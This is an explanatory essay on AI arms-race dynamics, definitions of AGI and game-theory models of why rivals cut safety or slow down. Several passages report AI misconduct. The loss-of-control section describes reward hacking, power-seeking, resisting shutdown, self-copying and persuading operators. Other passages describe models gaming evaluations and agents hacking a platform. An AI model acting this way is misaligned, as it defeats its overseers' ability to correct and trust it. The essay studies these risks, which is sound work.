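# Arms-Race Dynamics in AI Development and the Risk of Inadvertently Reaching General AI Capability

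## What a race, a threshold and an inadvertent crossing are

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because each fears that a rival will reach the goal first. That goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in such a race: the rival may win, the rivalry may end in war, and humans may lose control of the AI they have built.

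Developers are more likely to lose control of a general AI system if its arrival surprises them. They might reach general capability without intending to, without recognising it, or without having prepared to contain it. Any of these counts as inadvertently crossing a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a system needs different treatment.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It gains its abilities through training rather than line-by-line programming. Developers set up a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths (weights), and a training procedure changes the weights when the network's output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the stages. In pre-training, developers train the network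 on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify as correct, and penalises others. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

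Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A follower can get close for much less by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, but it narrows the leader's advantage.

The developer then turns the model into a usable system by adding an interface, filters and tools. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal instead of answering a single question. The model plans some steps, carries them out using a web browser, a stored memory or a computer interface, and uses the results to plan again, with little human supervision. Agents became much more common in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) connects one popular family of agents, OpenClaw, with concerns about security and about alignment, which is whether an AI pursues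 the goals that people meant to give it.

Release can mean access through a website or programming interface, which the developer can withdraw, or open weights, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Developers often use a model themselves before releasing it, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), as revised in 2026, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have been used this way before release. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, single out the "privileged tasks" that models do during internal deployment: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining development infrastructure. They cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was widely used internally during the later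 stages of its development.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will keep using their most advanced systems internally first. If so, a crossing would probably happen inside a company. Outsiders would have little information about it, and the model might already have access to the tools used to build its successor.

### The commercial race and the arms race

"Race" has several meanings. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) imposes no single definition on its contributors, and it points to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. Two meanings matter here.

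In the commercial race, developers compete for customers, investment and a technical lead. This competition puts pressure on anything that delays a launch, including safety testing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says companies cut corners because AI is hard to build safely and being first is profitable.

Fear for security drives arms races between states. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the same collection, explains this through the security dilemma, an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state acts to protect itself, another cannot tell whether the action is defensive, so it assumes the worst and responds in kind, which alarms the first state. Kreps argues that this cycle is harder to escape with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because missiles can be counted, while progress in AI happens in code,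 datasets and private computing clusters.

Each race can drive the other. A government that wants national dominance has a reason to remove rules that hold back its companies. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Companies, in turn, benefit when their government believes in a foreign threat. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they quote, concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a China racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry. They doubt that China is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to start if the story is widely believed.

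Kreps argues, against the usual view, that moving faster toward AGI could be safer, because the most dangerous time is the period before it, when states guess at one another's abilities. But she assumes that governments and competing companies can observe signals such as test results and the scale of training runs. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy. If they are right, racing would undermine the assumption her argument depends on.

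### Three ways to define AGI

OpenAI, in its charter of 2018, defined AGI by economic output: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The company has since put less weight on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

A second family of definitions is based on the breadth of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a theory of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. These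 scores are a year old and don't cover newer models, but the method still applies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from researchers at Google, also starts from a taxonomy of human cognition.

The AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition, as restated in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is based on learning instead. It requires a system to acquire new skills efficiently and solve novel problems that it was neither designed nor trained to solve. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle benchmarks on this principle, rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence. It argues that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at a task, which hides how well the system generalises.

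Suppose a developer has trained an office system on the records of every desk occupation in a rich country. It drafts contracts, closes accounts, writes software and settles insurance claims better and more cheaply than the people who used to do that work. It stores nothing from one day to the next. It fails at a new card game, or a tax form unlike any in its records, until the developer retrains it on a hundred thousand examples.

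The office system is AGI under OpenAI's definition if desk work makes up most economically valuable work, but that is a big "if", and the definition doesn't settle it. The system is not AGI under the measure of Hendrycks and colleagues, though it may be close. It cannot score above 90% because it stores no new memories, and it would lose more points for its trouble with unfamiliar problems. It is not AGI under Chollet's definition either, and it may be no closer than its weaker predecessors, because the developer achieved all of the improvement with data.

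Definitions of AGI also disagree about real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already are AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, against several families of definitions. Only a performance-based one supported it. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is better as an illustration of the disagreement than as a test of whether current systems are AGI. Because definitions differ, a racing developer that watches for one threshold can pass another without noticing. The office system could also do a good deal of harm, or give someone a good deal of power, whether or not anyone agreed to call it AGI.

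### Three senses of inadvertent crossing

A crossing is **unsought** if the developer did not aim at the ability. This can happen because developers choose the data and the rewards, but the abilities themselves come from optimisation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. However, "unsought" is a poor description of how a leading company would reach AGI if the company is openly trying to build it, as OpenAI's charter says it is. The term better suits a single component ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, or a smaller developer that only wanted a better coding assistant.

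A crossing is **unrecognised** when a model has the ability but its developer misses it. This could happen because tests understate what the model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment. The ability could also arrive after the test, when someone adds tools or lets the model compute for longer on each answer. The report also describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and practical performance, but this is mostly a matter of tests making systems look more useful than they are, which would cause false alarms rather than hide a crossing.

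In an **unprepared** crossing, the developer aimed at the ability and may well know that it has succeeded, but its safeguards, its security or the surrounding rules are not ready. The timing is inadvertent. Haste can cause this even when everyone recognizes the crossing, if the ability is developed faster than the means of containing it.

These can occur together. A company might plan for AGI in 2030, build it in 2028 and find out in 2029. But they call for different remedies. Better tests would help a company recognise that it had crossed the threshold, but wouldn't stop one that already knew and continued anyway.

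### The claim that a race leads to an uncontained crossing

In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, published in October 2025 on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly expect an unregulated race to lead some state or company to reach AGI in open, "connected" conditions, "taking us inadvertently across the AGI Rubicon". Many people, they write, think research that might cross the threshold belongs in air-gapped facilities, cut off from outside networks, much as work on virulent pathogens belongs in laboratories of the highest biosafety level. Martin and Kelly want a binding treaty on the conditions of development to prevent an inadvertent crossing.

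Their wording comes closest to an unprepared crossing, since they worry about developers who are "not fully prepared to contain" AGI. But they also write of frontier models that "run the risk" of crossing the threshold, which sounds unsought, and they do not separate the senses. Their case rests on government policy documents, surveys and scenarios of AI risk, and the comparison with pathogens. They offer no measurements of how laboratories behave under competition. The claim needs four links, and each could fail separately:

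1. Rivalry raises speed. This fails if developers would go just as fast without rivals, for the revenue or for the science.
2. Speed cuts precaution. Rendall and colleagues think it does because AGI built without regard for safety is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI. The link weakens if regulators or customers punish carelessness promptly enough.
3. The threshold is hard to see. An unrecognised crossing depends on this entirely. An unprepared one does not, although a blurred line makes it harder to know when preparations must be complete.
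4. Crossing it unprepared is dangerous. If early AGI turned out to be easy to correct or switch off, the other links would matter far less.

Even without rivals, a developer with a product to sell would have a reason to connect its AI systems to the web and other software, since an agent is useful largely because it has that access. Competition may explain how early and how carelessly developers do this, rather than whether they do it. But isolating a system would not guarantee safety. Martin and Kelly mention that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI critic, has long argued that an AGI in a secure facility could trick people into letting it out.

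### Why some researchers fear loss of control, and others doubt it

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Rendall and colleagues set out an argument for how this could happen. AI systems are trained with rewards that only approximate what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Good behaviour during training also does not reveal a system's goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gather power and resist correction, even without malice or consciousness. A system far cleverer than people might succeed, for instance by copying itself across the internet or by persuading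 its operators to leave it running.

Some evidence supports the early steps. Rendall and colleagues cite the August 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The final step remains a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

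Critics question different steps in the argument. Some philosophers suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at sound moral values, although it might recognise them without acting on them. Experts disagree on whether people would catch a misaligned system before it became powerful. The political scientist James Fearon questions whether superintelligence is a usable concept, since it is assumed to be something nobody can now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. Martin and Kelly acknowledge that many in the field think the danger is over-hyped. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but most did not. The survey predates the incidents of 2026.

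## Game theory of a single race: why rivals cut safety

Martin and Kelly assume that rivals in a hurry will neglect precautions. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when each side's own interest would lead it to do so, even if everyone understands the danger. The answers depend heavily on the payoffs, which modellers have to assume because there is little data to measure them.

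### How a narrow lead lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

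Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the degree to which the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4 a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

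Suppose that capabilities are public and team A leads team B by a gap d. If B accepts defeat, its expected value is (1 − e)s, where s is the chance that A's AI works and 1 − e is what A's success is worth to B. To win, B has to undercut A's safety by more than d, so its own AI would work with a probability just under s − d. B therefore does better by overtaking if s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s > d/e.

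So A can raise its safety to d/e without tempting B to overtake. It has no reason to choose a lower level, since it wants its AI to work once it has won. It can't go higher either. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice alone, B keeps its safety exactly d below A's and would win if A added any more. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e.

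With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.4. B could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, no better than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it expects from losing. If A had chosen 0.6, B would have chosen just under 0.4 and won, because it would expect nearly 0.4 from winning and only 0.3 from losing. If enmity rises to 1 with the same lead, A chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

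To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum m equally likely. A large m means that resources mostly settle the race. A small m means that a team can win by skimping. With two teams, the gap d has the probability density 2(m − d)/m², so small gaps are the most common. The risk is 1 − d/e for gaps below e and zero for larger ones. Averaging over all gaps, for e no larger than m, gives

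average risk = e/m − e²/(3m²).

Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for n teams reduces to this when n = 2. At e = 1, the risk is 67% for m = 1 and 42% for m = 2. Halving enmity to 0.5 at m = 2 lowers the risk to 23%. These percentages are useful for comparing races but not for forecasting, since nobody knows what m or e would be for a real race.

### More teams, and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

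| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, m = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, m = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, extra teams shrink the leader's margin: the average gap between the top two falls from m/3 with two teams to m/6 with five. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and m is large, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

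Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A leader might also share some technology with a rival that is behind and agrees to drop out. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader has an incentive to do this, as long as the two aren't too close in capability.

More surprisingly, teams can take greater risks when they know more about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about capabilities only slightly improves its chance of winning by skimping on safety, and it adds danger in every case where it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a close rival knows it will lose unless it skimps. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones skimp, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. That is rare when m is large, whereas two strong teams are fairly often close in capability. With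 low enmity, though, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the third row of the table shows.

In the model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now test their own models continually, so the realistic choice is between private and public knowledge of capabilities. Neither is always safer in the model, so the result doesn't show that developers should keep their capabilities secret.

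Later models also give reasons against secrecy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports that revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms change their speed over time and find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

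The model assumes that safety work slows developers down, so it cannot show that it does. If careful work also made AI more reliable and easier to sell, the leader would have less reason to skimp on safety. The model also fixes each developer's capabilities in advance, whereas real developers buy theirs in markets for chips and staff, as *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* points out. Finally, the winning team in the model knows exactly how unsafe its AI is, so the model covers the risk of reaching general AI unprepared but not the risk of reaching it without realising.

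### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. A safe team pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Teams earn some income from their products in each round, but an unsafe team earns none in a round when it is found out. The first team to finish wins a large prize.

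Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 virtual developers who, rather than calculating an equilibrium, tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally change strategy at random. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy their rival's previous move. This last strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it makes little difference in a short race, because in this model a team that loses ground to an unsafe rival in the first round never wins the prize.

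In a short race, the prize is so large that product income can be ignored. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, which rewards finishing early. Suppose an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (v = 1.5) but has a 60% chance of losing its winnings (p = 0.6), and a team that wins alone at safe speed earns 1 per round. Two safe teams get 0.5 each. If only one team is unsafe, it wins 1.5 with a 40% chance of keeping it, for an expected payoff of 0.6, and the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams expect 0.3 each. Each team therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if they had both been safe.

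The setback risk, p, determines whether this conflict arises. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 at this speed. But safety spreads through the population only if safe teams do better on average than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where copying successful teams leads everyone to the worse outcome. Regulation that restrains unsafe development helps in this range. Above 0.78, teams are careful anyway and regulation has no effect.

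When the risk is below 0.33, regulation does harm, because speed is worth the risk even if every team takes it. In a long race, where product income matters more than a distant prize, teams may be more careful than is good for them as a group if the risk is low. In that case, less monitoring raises welfare.

To use these results, a policymaker would need to know how risky the race is and how close the prize is, and people dispute both for AGI. Welfare here means the competitors' average payoff. When Han and colleagues let a setback hurt rival teams as well, the boundaries for a short race did not change. But the average still excludes harm to people outside the race, so a risk that looks worth taking to the racers could look very different to everyone else. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat AGI as the prize of one race, though it would probably require solving many separate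 problems on different timescales.

Adding more teams to a short race enlarges the dilemma zone until the zone of voluntary safety disappears, since any one unsafe team can win. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues modelled competition as a network and found much less unsafe behaviour when a few players had many links and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by concentrating on its best-connected members. However, their simulations had at least 100 players, while the frontier of AI has only a handful of companies. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether people behave like these simulated developers.

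### The prisoner's dilemma, and whether it describes states

The payoffs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 in the example above form a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two parties each have a reason to defect although both would gain from cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the same structure to people who want their country to race. (Both also worked with Rendall on the paper about the triple risk of a race.) Supporters of racing, on this account, believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The payoffs to states A and B, in that order, are then:

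| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, but both get 2 if they race and would get 3 if they both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this matrix misrepresents a state's own interests. They begin by lowering the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. An AI with the wrong goals might take over, but even an obedient one could help a small group seize power or give a frightened rival a reason to attack first. Technical safety research mainly addresses the danger of wrong goals, and racing weakens that research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers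 have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger also do little good if the developer can't stop without falling behind.

They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead but would also be more likely to lose control of its AI.

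Even with these two changes, racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not, while a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A third change raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate could share safety research, agree on rules and reduce the danger of war. Each state then does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. The argument against racing therefore depends on whether states can obtain the benefits of cooperation.

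Whether a state should hold back also depends on how much it trusts its rival. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in three. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that the order of the payoffs is right, and other numbers in the same order could put the threshold almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that if a rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one's own country does. Joining in adds a little danger but greatly reduces the chance that the rival ends up dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, but they deny that any state is in that position. They thought no race to AGI was under way when they wrote, since governments were investing relatively little in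 frontier systems and many strong models had open weights. A state that starts racing also makes its rival more likely to race. Deterrence or an agreement with inspections could stop a rival at less risk, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about deterrence because it might escalate into war.

This answers the claim that a race is inevitable. It is less useful to a government that already has good evidence of a rival's crash programme, and the evidence that there was no race dates from 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that human extinction may be much worse for a state than a rival's domination, which could matter more than any of their revisions. If so, the payoff when both race would fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even against a rival that was certain to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores a similar possibility with a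 model in which a country chooses between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can take dangerous steps even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. Each judges independently whether the action would do good. The action happens if even one of them thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement.

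Suppose five developers are each considering a step that is in fact unsafe, such as giving a new model unrestricted access to the internet. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty developers it is 88%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N developers who each err with probability p. Any developer that goes ahead does so because it sincerely believes the step is safe, not out of greed or carelessness. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better model than Armstrong and colleagues' race for a developer that crosses a threshold without recognising it.

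Sharing information can greatly reduce the danger. If the five developers' errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and all five agree to act on their average estimate, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 41% to about 0.2%. But Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing takes resources, that people may not know who else is in a position to act, and that the information may itself be dangerous to spread. People also still disagree after seeing the same facts, and competing companies have commercial reasons for secrecy.

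The errors of AI developers are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar methods and tests, and a flaw in a shared test could mislead all of them. If their errors were identical, all five would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one took the step would be 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 29%. Correlation therefore weakens both the curse and the remedy. At a correlation of 0.5, acting on the average estimate leaves a 5% chance of error, and if the errors are identical, sharing estimates achieves nothing. When developers with correlated errors do go wrong, several may take the step at once.

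A developer can also protect against the curse without talking to anyone. It can assume it is the most optimistic of the group, since that is when its decision matters, and demand stronger evidence before acting. For a simple case where benefits and errors are equally variable, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 times the typical error, and four only if it is above the typical error itself. This works if the others show the same restraint, but a developer in a race has a reason not to.

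The unilateralist's curse applies to blocking an action as well as taking one. If a moratorium needs every developer to take part, a single developer that wrongly thinks it is harmful can block it.

People disagree about how often the curse does damage in practice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that acting without general consent has usually turned out well, and cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. For example, a chemist who is too hopeful about a molecule can safely pass it on, because later drug trials exist to catch the mistake. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future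 AI fits all three. A historical record made up mostly of correctable mistakes is weak evidence about a mistake that can't be undone.

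## Game theory of pace: whether greater danger slows rivals

In most of the models so far, rivals choose how careful to be. They can also choose how fast to go, and many people hope they will slow down once the danger is great enough. Recent models differ on whether this happens. In some, greater danger leads rivals to develop more slowly than they could so that safety work keeps up. In another, greater danger does not delay rivals and can even make them act sooner.

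### Two firms that can slow down at any time

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety, which represents alignment research and institutional readiness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends on the more capable firm. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, defined as the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

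A firm racing at full speed raises its own profit by α per year and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. If both race, each firm's profit grows by α − β per year.

Suppose that α − β is 0.20, that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), and that both firms start level with the safety threshold. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard jumps to a fixed value λ as soon as capability passes safety. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.10 a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow at 0.20 a year with hazard λ, which is worth as much as risk-free growth of 0.20 − λ. Both therefore prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing once the hazard exceeds 0.10, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. If firms discount future profits at 30% a year, pacing is worth five years of today's profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years' profit at a hazard of 0.05, five at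 0.10 and four at 0.15.

But a firm can't get the benefits of joint pacing by slowing down alone. If it is level with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger at all, because the rival's capability now sets the hazard. A firm with a lead can hold the danger down for a while, but it pays more to do so alone. When both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)α of growth and gets (1 − g)β back, because its rival is also advancing more slowly. When only the leader slows, it gets nothing back. This gives two cutoffs:

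- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm would gain by racing, whatever the other did.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

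The second cutoff depends on α itself, not just on the difference of 0.20 between α and β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.15, two firms that expect each other to pace will do so, because a rival would immediately match any firm that sped up, leaving it no lead. But two firms that expect each other to race will race, although both would be better off pacing. If α were 1 and β were 0.8, the firms would still prefer pacing once the hazard reached 0.10, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 0.50. Dangerous races therefore persist most where firms profit mainly at each other's expense.

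Greater danger can slow rivals in this model, but over a wide range of hazard levels it makes slowing down possible, not certain. At a hazard of 0.15 and the same discount rate, two evenly matched firms would wait about a year at most for safety to catch up. If safety had already fallen further behind, they would rather race, since they would give up growth during a long pause and still be exposed to the danger they had created. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

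### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at the end of a race, when either of two states could deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI works as intended and is worth V, of which the state that deployed second gets a share S. Otherwise it is misaligned, and both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

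- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Each state therefore wants to deploy first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be.

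Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the AGI has an 80% chance of working, and that the winner takes everything (S = 0). The formulas give these thresholds for V:

| Loss to each state from a catastrophe | A state wants to deploy first | Deploying breaks even for the leader | Deploying breaks even for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
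| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If AGI is worth 30 and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. A state would therefore deploy first even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Greater danger can even push a state to deploy sooner if it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If the state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has a 75% chance, letting the rival go first adds an expected loss of 5. The threshold for deploying first then falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and a worse catastrophe would lower it further. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would slow a race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

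Tan's result assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys immediately and at the same risk, because he compares leading only with following. In the example, both states would do better if neither deployed yet, because they would lose nothing now and could use the time for safety research. A state that expected its rival to wait would wait too. Tan openly treats the rival's acceleration as the default rather than as a choice that anyone could deter. His model explains why a state would act recklessly when it is sure its rival is about to deploy, but not how it came to be sure.

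### Where the disagreement comes from

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, considers states that haven't yet started to race. According to Tan, it finds that cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the first-mover advantage. A state that raced against a restrained rival would then lose more than it gained, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

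Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, on these assumptions, a race would also raise the risks of a great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

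These conclusions partly agree. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to race will also race, as a state does in Tan's model. The models differ mainly in whether anything could change that expectation, which depends on three assumptions.

The models differ in whether a step can be undone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause and resume at any time, so a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow. In Tan's model, deployment ends the game, so nobody can respond to it. Most AI development looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since companies can postpone training runs and releases. Tan's model would fit a final step that gave its owner permanent control, if such a step exists.

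A threat to respond works only if the other side's behaviour is visible. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Without immediate observation, a firm might keep pacing while its rival pulled ahead.

The size of the prize also affects how much danger it takes to deter a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the second-placed firm still earns profits and can catch up if the leader pauses, whereas Tan assumes that the second-placed state gets almost nothing and loses its sovereignty. Abraham and colleagues' condition depends directly on this assumption. Even a modest risk of catastrophe could outweigh a few good years of business, but the risk would have to be far greater to deter a state that expects permanent subjection if it comes second. A company and a government could therefore agree about the danger of AGI and still disagree about whether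 to race.

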